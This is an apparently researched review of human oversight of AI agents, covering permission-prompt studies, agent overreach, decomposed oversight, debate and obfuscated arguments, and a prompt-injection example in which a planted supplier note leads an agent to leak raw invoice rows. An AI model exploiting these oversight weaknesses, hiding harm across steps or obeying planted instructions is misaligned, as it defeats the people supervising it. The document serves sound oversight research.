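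This idea is hard to apply to permission prompts, because the user has to see the agent's proposal in order to judge it. The software could still hide the agent's reassuring description, or an automatic reviewer's verdict, until the user had marked the bare command as safe or unsafe. A stricter version would ask the user what the agent should do next before revealing the command. That would expose any mismatch between the user's answer and the command, but a developer who did this 200 times a day would be doing much of the agent's planning, so it makes sense only for a handful of consequential steps.

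## How well people judge the actions of AI agents

Two experiments from August 2026 directly tested how people judge requests from AI agents, with very different results. In one, paid testers in a coding session refused about one in seven dangerous commands. In the other, members of the public supervising a simulated personal assistant refused more than half of the actions that went beyond its task.

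### A dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic ran the larger experiment before making its automatic reviewer the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

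Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The automatic reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that it had allowed, so both caught 137 and both missed 110.

The testers refused about 5% of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer missed, so they weren't catching a different kind of danger. Adding their refusals to the reviewer's would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People who saw only what the reviewer had let through might have read more carefully, but the study didn't test that.

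Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation or tiredness could explain this fall, but so could differences in how fast testers worked. Suppose the dangerous command appeared half an hour into every session. A tester who took a minute over each prompt would have seen 30 by then, and one who took 20 seconds would have seen 90. The group with 50 or more prompts would then contain the testers who read least, so its refusal rate could be lower even if nobody's attention had changed. Anthropic's post doesn't explain how the timing of the dangerous command was chosen, so this possibility can't be ruled out.

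The low detection rate at the start of a session matters more than its later fall. Even early on, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. If detection had stayed at its early rate, the overall rate would have been about 17% instead of 13.6%, so shorter sessions or more breaks would have fixed only a small part of the problem.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, but Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused harmless ones. If they refused 3% of the harmless commands, which is roughly how often ordinary users refuse prompts of any kind, they were four or five times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one, so some of them must have been reading the commands. If they refused 13.6% of the harmless commands too, they couldn't tell the two apart.

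The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. A programmer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the commands. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, so they should have been easier to catch than the plausible but excessive actions in Anthropic's incident log. The detection rate in real work could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

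It is also unclear how much the testers knew about programming. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Someone who can't read a shell command is unlikely to recognise a dangerous one, however closely they look.

Anthropic published the experiment in the post that announced the new default, so it had an interest in the result. The post doesn't list the planted commands, and a test made up of clearly dangerous commands favors the automatic reviewer, whose main purpose is to block destructive and irreversible actions. These are good reasons to be cautious about the size of the gap between people and the reviewer, but weaker reasons to doubt that people did badly, since 910 of 1,053 testers approved a command they should have rejected.

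In the same post, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is consistent with the experiment if such reviews are rare and deliberate, rather than just more prompts in a long series.

### Harm in ordinary use

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from an earlier Anthropic figure of 93% cited by Salerno and colleagues. Users may have become less careful, but agents may also have given them fewer reasons to refuse.

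The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that people still see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

Anthropic compared outcomes in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severity ran from 0, such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, irreversible harm to a whole company, with 7 being comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher, from an action the user hadn't explicitly requested, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the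 automatic reviewer. Manual sessions also had a higher rate of harm at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of manual and automatic sessions its systems flagged. If they flagged 3,000 of a million manual sessions and 10,000 of a million automatic ones, serious unrequested harm would appear in 189 of the flagged manual sessions and 240 of the flagged automatic ones. The automatic reviewer would then have a worse record than manual review. If the flagging rates were equal, it would have a much better one.

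Users also chose their own mode, since the automatic reviewer wasn't yet the default. Those who switched to it may have had better backups or safer projects, which would make it look more protective than it is. But they may also have used it for longer tasks, with more chances for something to go wrong in each session, which would make it look less protective. The flagged sessions are consistent with the experiment but would be weak evidence without it.

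### Unauthorised actions in plain language

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people who didn't work in software as they supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, an airport trip and the tasks that followed it. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's goals and seven went beyond them. Each action came with a plain description that included the data, recipient or amount of money involved. Thirty-four of the participants had to allow or deny every action.

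Those 34 people refused 59.6% of the unauthorised actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, so they can't have been refusing at random. They took an average of 142 seconds to make all 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each, which is close to the time Americans spent on a neutral cookie banner. A few seconds can evidently be enough for a fairly good decision when the request is short and clear.

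Only seven of the 34 participants approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling, but 30 approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Yan counted the call as unauthorised because it wasn't part of the assigned task, though many people would welcome it. Excluding the call, participants refused about 68% of the unauthorised actions. Personal preference explains some of the other approvals less easily. Twelve participants let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages.

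This result may also overstate how well people judge an assistant's actions. Just before the simulated day, participants answered eight questions about when an assistant should act alone, ask first or never act. The questions covered spending, sending, deleting and private data, the same areas where the assistant later overstepped. The whole session took about 11 minutes and involved no real money or messages.

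### Why one group refused so many more

The two experiments differed in almost every way that earlier research suggests could matter.

| | Anthropic's testers | Yan's per-action group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1,053 paid testers | 34 people from outside the software industry |
| Prompts in a session | more than 50 for some | 18 |
| Bad requests | one | seven |
| What the prompt showed | a command | a plain description of the action |
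| Other work | a coding task | none |
| Bad requests refused | 13.6% | 59.6% |
| Good requests refused | not reported | about 6% |

Session length can't explain much of the gap, because even early in their sessions Anthropic's testers refused 17% of the dangerous commands, more than 40 percentage points below the rate in Yan's group.

The wording of the prompts could explain more. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. They judged that a failure of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. When one user asked Codex to replace a word in a file, the prompt showed a dense chain of shell commands. Another prompt showed only `python3 setup.py`, which, like `npm test`, reveals little about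 what will run. People post reports when something has gone wrong, so this collection can't show how often prompts mislead. Unclear wording should also have been less of a problem in Anthropic's experiment, at least for testers who could read commands, because the danger was in the command itself.

The testers also had a coding task to finish, which refusing a command could have delayed, while Yan's participants only had to supervise. Research on automation complacency suggests that this difference alone would lead the testers to miss more.

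Another possible explanation is the frequency of bad requests, which could in principle account for the whole gap. In Yan's experiment, 39% of the requests were unauthorised, so participants soon had reason to suspect the next one. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones, and the prevalence effect would make them demand more evidence before refusing. With the same two bell curves as before, someone as good as Yan's participants at telling good requests from bad would catch only 13.6% of the bad ones if they refused only 2 in 1,000 harmless requests. But if the testers refused 3% of harmless commands, their sensitivity was less than half that of Yan's group (about 0.8 standard deviations compared with 1.8). Anthropic could settle which is closer to the truth by publishing how often the testers refused harmless commands.

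Another of Yan's groups provides some evidence against the frequency of bad requests as the main cause. For these 44 people, a model let eight necessary actions run and passed the other ten to them for approval. Seven of those ten were unauthorised, so bad requests made up 70% of their prompts, but they refused a slightly smaller share of them, 53.9%. Perhaps they assumed that the model had already screened out the worst, or perhaps making bad requests more frequent has little effect once they are common.

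Neither experiment varied these differences one at a time, so the results don't show how much each contributed to the gap. Everyday work with a coding agent is more like Anthropic's experiment, because sessions are long, the user is busy and harmful requests are rare. The 13.6% figure is therefore the better guide to how programmers respond to ordinary permission prompts, though it might be higher when their own files are at stake. Yan's figure is a better guide to what people can do when they have only a few plainly worded questions to think about.

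### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Many programmers read an agent's code before they use it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) examined whether they also review the actions it asks permission to take. The study surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about how often they approved seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords, without close review.

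Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. Chance could easily explain this difference, so reading code carefully seems to be a separate habit from reading approval prompts carefully.

The 61% figure may make these developers sound more careless than they are. It includes anyone who often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, which may be sensible if the action is looking something up online. For individual types, the share of all respondents who did this ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. But 21% is still a lot of people to be giving an agent easy access to passwords.

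Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful about approving actions. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and click through more prompts. The difference remained, though other differences between the groups could still explain it. For most types of action, developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving them without close review more often than other developers did.

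Developers in the survey who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets, without close review. A survey can't show whether inspecting diffs made them more careful or they did it because they were already careful.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of 107 practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so practitioners may be less careful than they say.

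People do seem to save some of their attention for dangerous requests. About 77% of the practitioners said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. This could work well if people reliably noticed which requests were dangerous, but Anthropic's testers mostly didn't notice a clearly dangerous command. Deadlines can also lead people to stop checking. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver some work, recalled deciding, "I'm not going to read anything."

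### Checking finished work

Programmers who skip the prompts may hope to catch mistakes in the result. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people catch such mistakes, using 36 participants who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks didn't catch. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

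Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

Participants missed defects mainly because they didn't know what to look for. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the required checks, such as trying an example or asking the agent to review its code. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't have revealed this. A participant had to think to enter a charge and an equal refund, then notice that the balance wasn't zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

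Participants' confidence gave almost no warning that they had missed a defect. After missing a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Time spent was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But finding and fixing a defect also takes time, so the extra minutes may partly be a result of success. Skill seemed to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

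A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the pattern suggestive. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one. If the brief effect is real, it might help explain why Yan's participants, who saw an unauthorised request every two or three prompts, stayed alert.

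Participants in the experiment judged code, not permission prompts. They missed most of the silent defects even though they could take as long as they liked. Reviewing finished work is therefore not a dependable substitute for reading prompts, and it also comes too late to prevent harm that the agent has already done.

### Watching and interrupting

A developer can also let the agent run and step in only when something looks wrong. Anthropic studied how Claude Code's users do this in February 2026. According to Blockchain News, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of the agent's work before it stops.)

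A summary of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, describes the rising share of automatic approvals as a change of method, in which people stop reviewing each action and intervene only when needed. On that view, the rise isn't a sign of neglect. Experienced users may have learned which moments matter, and someone following the whole task may notice that it is going wrong even when each command looks fine.

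The figures also have less flattering explanations. A new user who dislikes a command can press No, but an experienced user who has turned off the prompts can object only by interrupting, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasises how small the rise is. People who reach 750 sessions are also self-selected, and they probably give the agent harder tasks, which may need more correction. The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), includes Anthropic's caution that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users adjusting the settings to suit preferences they already had.

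People say they interrupt agents mostly because of problems with the quality of the work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% because its approach was wrong or too complicated. By comparison, 34% said they did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. This doesn't show that people ignore risky commands, which are rarer than bad approaches. But because most interruptions correct the work, the number of interruptions can't be used to measure how often people catch risky commands.

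Some developers hardly watch agents work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in mid-2025, 12 of them at a single large technology company. They found four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it worked and reviewing the result. The developers rarely monitored the agent, and most put their effort into plans and reviews. Several treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had then done. The developers often gave the agent small tasks that finished quickly, which made monitoring less necessary. In the more recent survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% of practitioners said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, but 40% said they let an agent run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose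 more than one answer, and some evidently chose both.

Interrupting an agent is meaningful oversight when a task goes wrong slowly, but poor protection against a single destructive command. If an agent spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong part of a program, someone who checks after three minutes can stop it and lose little. Longer runs are also harder to watch. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, and people in Mackworth's clock-watching experiment were already performing worse after half an hour.

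Researchers could use Anthropic's planted-command method to measure how reliably users stop harmful actions when they watch an agent work. They could show a harmful action in the agent's output while the user has automatic approval turned on, then record whether the user presses Escape before the action would have finished.

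## Whether approving every step controls the whole task

A person could judge every permission prompt sensibly and still lose control of the task, because the harm may come from how the steps combine. AI safety researchers have worked on a broader version of this problem since the 2010s. They expect AI systems to take on work that is too large or difficult for anyone to check all at once. Decomposed oversight is any scheme that splits such work into pieces small enough for people to judge.

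Per-step approval is a crude form of decomposed oversight. In the researchers' schemes, someone divides the task so that judging the pieces helps to judge the whole. Permission prompts divide it wherever the agent needs to run a command, and those may not be the best points for a person to tell whether the task is going wrong.

### The case for small judgments

Paul Christiano, who worked on this problem at OpenAI, proposed an approval-directed agent, which considers its possible next actions, estimates how highly its overseer would rate each one after thinking about it at length, and takes the one with the highest estimate. Christiano hoped that if the overseer's judgments are consistent, steps they would approve one by one will lead to behaviour they would approve of as a whole. An overseer who doesn't want the agent to lie would give lying a low rating, so the agent wouldn't lie. *"Act-based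 approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, a later forum post, describes this intuition as one foundation of Christiano's work, and warns that it "sounds much simpler than it is".

Overseers can't rate what they don't understand. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to extend their understanding, called iterated amplification. A person facing a hard question splits it into easier ones, gives each to a copy of the current AI, and combines the answers. The researchers then train the AI to produce the combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant in the next round. For example, a person comparing two designs for a city's transit system might have copies of the AI estimate construction costs, forecast ridership and look for risks. The person would then decide how much each consideration matters, and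 nobody would have to wait ten years to see which design worked.

This depends on a person with several copies of the AI doing better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues consider this a modest requirement, because the AI can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10% better than one. Their experiments didn't test whether people can do this. They used five small computational puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and a hand-written program split them up. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

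The research organisation Ought made a related case for supervising an AI's process instead of its outcomes. An AI that learns only from outcomes may learn to fool whatever measures them, and for some questions the outcome arrives decades too late. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) describes someone deciding whether to take iron supplements. They could look for relevant studies, ask whether each was a randomised trial on people like them, discard those that weren't and summarise the rest. A reviewer could check any of these steps without waiting to see what the iron does. But someone has to break the long task into short ones that are "independently meaningful", which Ought calls the fundamental problem. Ought also expected developers to feel strong pressure to train all the parts together for a better overall score, after which no part could be understood alone.

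*MONA* (2025) applied similar reasoning to AI systems that act in several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an early step for what it leads to later, so an agent can learn to set up a trick several steps ahead without its overseer recognizing what the early steps are for. MONA trains the agent on each step's immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of how useful that step will be later. A step that sets up a trick then earns nothing extra if the overseer can't see its purpose. The agent may still learn to exploit the overseer's mistakes about a single step, but the researchers regard that as the easier problem to fix.

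If MONA works as intended, it makes per-step approval safer, because the agent has no reason to spread a harmful plan over several steps. MONA wouldn't prevent harm that builds up by accident or because of an attacker's instructions.

These proposals also use people's judgments mostly to train an AI, and training can tolerate some wrong judgments if the rest are roughly right. Permission prompts leave less room for error, since approving one wrong command can delete a database. A way of splitting tasks that slightly improves people's judgments may therefore be enough for amplification but far from enough for a programmer approving commands.

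### Books and mathematics

OpenAI ran an early large test with human judges. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained a model to summarise short passages of a novel, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. People judged each summary only against the text it directly summarised, so they didn't have to read the whole book. Reading it would have made each judgment cost more than 50 times as much.

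Two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated the model's summaries. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, though on average they were still much worse than human ones. The model belonged to the GPT-3 family, so its scores are weak evidence about AI today, but the way it failed is still instructive. Summaries of whole books scored significantly lower than summaries at any single stage, because errors accumulated from one level to the next.

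Some of the errors were hard to see from within a single piece. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A judge who had read only that passage would have had little reason to object. Wu and colleagues also describe a problem that judging chapters one at a time could not fix. A novel might build up resentment between two characters through dozens of small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. Every chapter summary could then be good while the book summary missed a main theme.

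Step-by-step checking suits mathematics much better. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared feedback on a model's final answers with feedback on each step of its reasoning, using 800,000 human labels for individual steps. Feedback on steps worked significantly better, and the resulting model solved 78% of a sample of competition problems. Current models do far better, but the comparison is still the best-known evidence for judging work in small pieces.

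The result doesn't transfer easily to an agent's commands. In mathematics, if the starting point is right and every step follows from the ones before it, the conclusion must be right, but a series of acceptable commands isn't guaranteed to have an acceptable result. The people labelling the steps also saw errors often. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) used 150 problems from the same data, and 129 of their 1,152 steps (11.2%) contained an error. At that rate, a labeller would see an error about every nine steps, often enough to avoid much of the prevalence effect.

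Developers have since found ways to label mathematical steps without people. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes methods that score a step by how often solutions continued from it reach the right answer. It also describes formal languages in which a computer can check a proof exactly. Neither approach helps much with deciding whether a particular file should go to a particular person, because there is often no answer key or formal rule for that decision.

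### What splitting a task assumes

Decomposed oversight works only if people can judge each piece without seeing the rest, any serious error shows up in at least one piece, and pieces that are acceptable separately make an acceptable whole. Each of these conditions sometimes failed for the book summaries, while mathematics comes close to meeting all three.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested splitting on a wider range of tasks. The study collected answers to 1,886 questions from more than 420 people and the model GPT-5-mini. The model then split 191 questions on which it had low confidence into about nine subquestions each, on average. It answered the subquestions and passed on to people the roughly one-fifth where its confidence was below 80%. Finally, it combined all the answers into one for each original question.

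Splitting raised accuracy by 10 percentage points on questions that required searching for facts, 18 points on very hard exam questions and 25 points on reading comprehension. It lowered accuracy by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions and made no difference on three sets of questions about deception. These figures are rough because the final test used only 122 questions from eight sets, about 15 per set. People received only 0.5% of the subquestions in the reading comprehension set, so most of the improvement there probably came from the model.

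The deception questions, in which people judged whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, are the closest to overseeing an agent. Splitting failed on them because the model divided the conversation by topic, for example into subquestions about gardening advice, and never included the question about suspicious behaviour. People could have answered every subquestion correctly without considering that question. Permission prompts can leave out the main question in the same way. A user may decide separately whether an agent can read a folder, create a file and send an email, without being asked whether the agent is still doing what they wanted.

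Xu and colleagues suggest instructing the model to keep the purpose of the evaluation in view when it splits a task. They tested only one way of splitting tasks, one model and non-experts, so a better method might work well. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), which builds on their work, still treats as open questions which tasks can be usefully split and how to preserve the aim of oversight when splitting them.

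Splitting seems to work better when somebody has already written down what to check. In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (2026), AI judges assessed legal work against long lists of criteria. A single judge agreed less with lawyers' labels when it had more than about twenty criteria to consider at once, and dividing the list among several calls to the model improved agreement. But on a second set of only 22 questions, stronger models did about as well with the whole list as with a divided one. And a checklist avoids the problem in the deception study only if it includes the right question.

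People can judge each piece of work correctly and still go wrong when they combine the pieces. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses a future in which AI agents do most of the research into whether the next AI is safe. Suppose the agents produce ten papers, each with evidence that the next AI is safe and each with a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten papers are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on the same theory, which has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that they are all wrong could be 10%. A reviewer who reads each paper separately can't tell which is the case.

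Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that existing methods of decomposed oversight cannot combine related judgments like these well. They also expect some pieces to remain so difficult that experts disagree about them. They still think splitting a task is useful if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of safety research.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

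An AI could mislead its overseers by deliberately making errors hard to find. Researchers have studied this through debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which has the better case. The debaters break their arguments into smaller and smaller claims until they reach one that the person can judge. An honest debater is supposed to win by pointing to the flawed claim in its opponent's argument.

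Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported that debate often failed when people played the debaters. A dishonest debater could build a long argument with only a few flawed steps, arranged so that neither debater knew where the flaws were. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was false but could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater could make the same objection to a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

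Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number from cryptography. A standard test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no factors below some number X and none above X, and is therefore prime. At least one of those claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which without learning something about the factors. Splitting the range further produces a huge number of smaller claims, almost all of them true.

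Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to work, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. But their debaters built less obvious versions for ordinary physics questions, including one about icebergs.

The judge can't always check every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation may be short in the form an AI uses but far too long to write out in steps a person can judge, so the judge can check only part of the argument. If an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them wrong, and the judge checks 50 at random, they will miss the error 95% of the time. The 50 correct steps they see will then look just like 50 steps from a sound argument.

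One reply is to trust only arguments whose conclusions would still hold if a few steps were wrong. For example, a conclusion might fail only if at least 100 of the 1,000 steps were wrong. If that many were wrong, checking 50 steps at random would find at least one bad step more than 99% of the time. Barnes and Christiano accept these arguments and ones short enough to check in full, but they think many important decisions can't be justified by either kind. Researchers have since designed a form of debate that lets the honest side win with about as much computing as its opponent uses, provided the conclusion is stable in a similar sense. It is still unclear how many real tasks meet that condition.

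A person who answers every permission prompt sees every step that triggers one, so they won't miss a bad command among those steps the way someone checking only a sample could. But they can still approve it if it looks like all the others. When the agent gives a long justification for a plan, they may also face an obfuscated argument, in which each sentence can seem reasonable and they have no practical way to find the one that isn't.

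### How much protection several chances give

Defenders of per-step approval can point out that a harmful task often contains several bad steps, so a reviewer who misses one may catch another. Suppose a task has *k* visibly bad steps and the reviewer has a chance *d* of refusing each one. If the judgments are independent, the chance that they refuse at least one is

1 − (1 − *d*)^*k*

A reviewer who catches each dangerous step with probability *d* misses all *k* of them with probability (1 − *d*)ᵏ. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. For a task with five such commands, the formula gives a 52% chance of at least one refusal, which is much more reassuring than the 13.6% rate for a single command.

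But the judgments probably aren't independent if the same person makes all five. Someone who has stopped reading by the first bad command is likely to miss the others too. In the extreme case, 13.6% of reviewers catch every bad command and the rest catch none, so the chance of a refusal stays at 13.6% however many bad commands there are. The true chance is probably between this and the figure for independent judgments. The table includes a hypothetical group in which a fifth of reviewers refuse half of all bad commands and the others refuse 4.5%, for the same average of 13.6%.

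| Bad commands in the task | Independent judgments | A careful fifth of reviewers | Reviewers catch all or none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 13.6% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| 5 | 52% | 36% | 13.6% |
| 10 | 77% | 49% | 13.6% |
| 20 | 95% | 68% | 13.6% |

Each tester in Anthropic's experiment saw only one dangerous command, so the results can't show which column is closest to the truth. Planting several dangerous commands in the same session would show this.

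Catching one bad command also may not prevent the harm. With five bad commands and independent judgments, an average of 3.3 would run even if the first refusal ended the whole task. That might be harmless if the agent needed all five to do any damage, as when it has to collect, pack and upload private files. If each command deletes a different customer's records, most of the damage will already have happened.

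The formula doesn't help when no step in a harmful task looks bad, because a reviewer would then refuse those steps only as often as harmless ones. If that is 3% of the time, the reviewer has a 46% chance of refusing at least one step in a 20-step task, whether the task is harmful or harmless. Adding more steps produces more refusals, but doesn't make them any better at separating harmful tasks from harmless ones.

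### Harm that no single step shows

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes how an action that looks acceptable on its own can break a user's rule for the whole task. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Instructions that an attacker planted in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed it to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, but sending the raw rows would break the user's rule.

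This is a cumulative violation, which someone can recognise only by reading the request together with earlier steps. In a local violation, such as sending a file to a forbidden address, the request itself contains the evidence. Reading a prompt more carefully can help with a local violation, but it can't reveal a cumulative one if the prompt leaves out where the file's contents came from.

The legal scholar Daniel Solove found a similar weakness in privacy law, which relies heavily on asking people to consent to each use of their data. Solove (2012) argues in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* that such consent is often not meaningful. Many privacy harms come from combining data that different organisations collected over time, and people can hardly weigh that risk when they don't know how others will use the data later. Someone might reasonably let a supermarket record their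 purchases, a fitness app record their exercise and a map record their journeys. A company that obtained all three records could work out that the person was ill, which they had never agreed to reveal.

Solove therefore thinks that the costs and benefits of sharing data should be judged cumulatively. But he also sees a dilemma, because the obvious alternative is for lawmakers to decide for people, which takes away their freedom to choose. AI agents may be easier to oversee. The supermarket, the app and the map service don't normally share a record of everything a person has consented to, whereas an agent's steps often pass through one program that could keep such a record and show the user the steps' combined effect.

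### Showing people what the steps add up to

Hossain and colleagues tested whether showing this history helps. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions about an agent working with email, documents or purchasing, for 960 in total. Half of the requests were harmful, and two thirds of the harmful ones were cumulative violations.

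The simplest screen gave a short description of the action, and a second added its exact details, such as the file and recipient. A third also showed the user's original instructions and a complete chronological log of earlier steps. The last, which Hossain and colleagues call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but connected them. In the invoice example, it showed that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. It left the person to decide whether this broke the user's rule.

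| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Questions about the situation answered correctly | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

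Approvals of harmful requests fell by more than half between the simplest screen and the last one. Most of that improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of organising it is much less certain. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, after adjusting for task type and other differences. The 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may have made no difference. They also hadn't registered their analysis in advance.

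Part of the larger improvement may not carry over to ordinary users either. The two simpler screens left out the user's original instructions. A real user wrote those instructions and might remember them, so seeing them would probably help that user less than it helped the volunteers acting as reviewers.

People using the simplest screen refused 45% of harmful requests but only 8% of harmless ones, so they weren't just guessing. If every group saw the same mixture of requests, 40 of the 120 harmful requests in each group were local violations. Even if people refused all 40, they must also have refused at least 14 of the 80 cumulative violations, or 17.5%. The short descriptions of some cumulative violations may therefore have contained clues that an agent's prompts in real use may not.

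The fuller screens took longer to use. At the median speeds, a person answering 100 requests a day would spend about 55 minutes with the ledger and 27 minutes with the short description. Participants also rated the two fullest screens as considerably more demanding. They approved seven fewer of the 120 harmless requests with the ledger than with the short description. This small difference could be due to chance, but it would matter if it were real.

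Because half of the requests in the study were harmful, its results understate the problem of needless refusals in ordinary work. Suppose only 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and people refuse harmful and harmless requests at the same rates as in the study. Switching from the short description to the ledger would then cause about 190 more needless refusals for each additional harmful request caught. People would probably refuse fewer requests of both kinds if harmful ones were rare, so the ledger would cause fewer needless refusals but also catch fewer harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues say that future studies should vary how often harmful requests appear.

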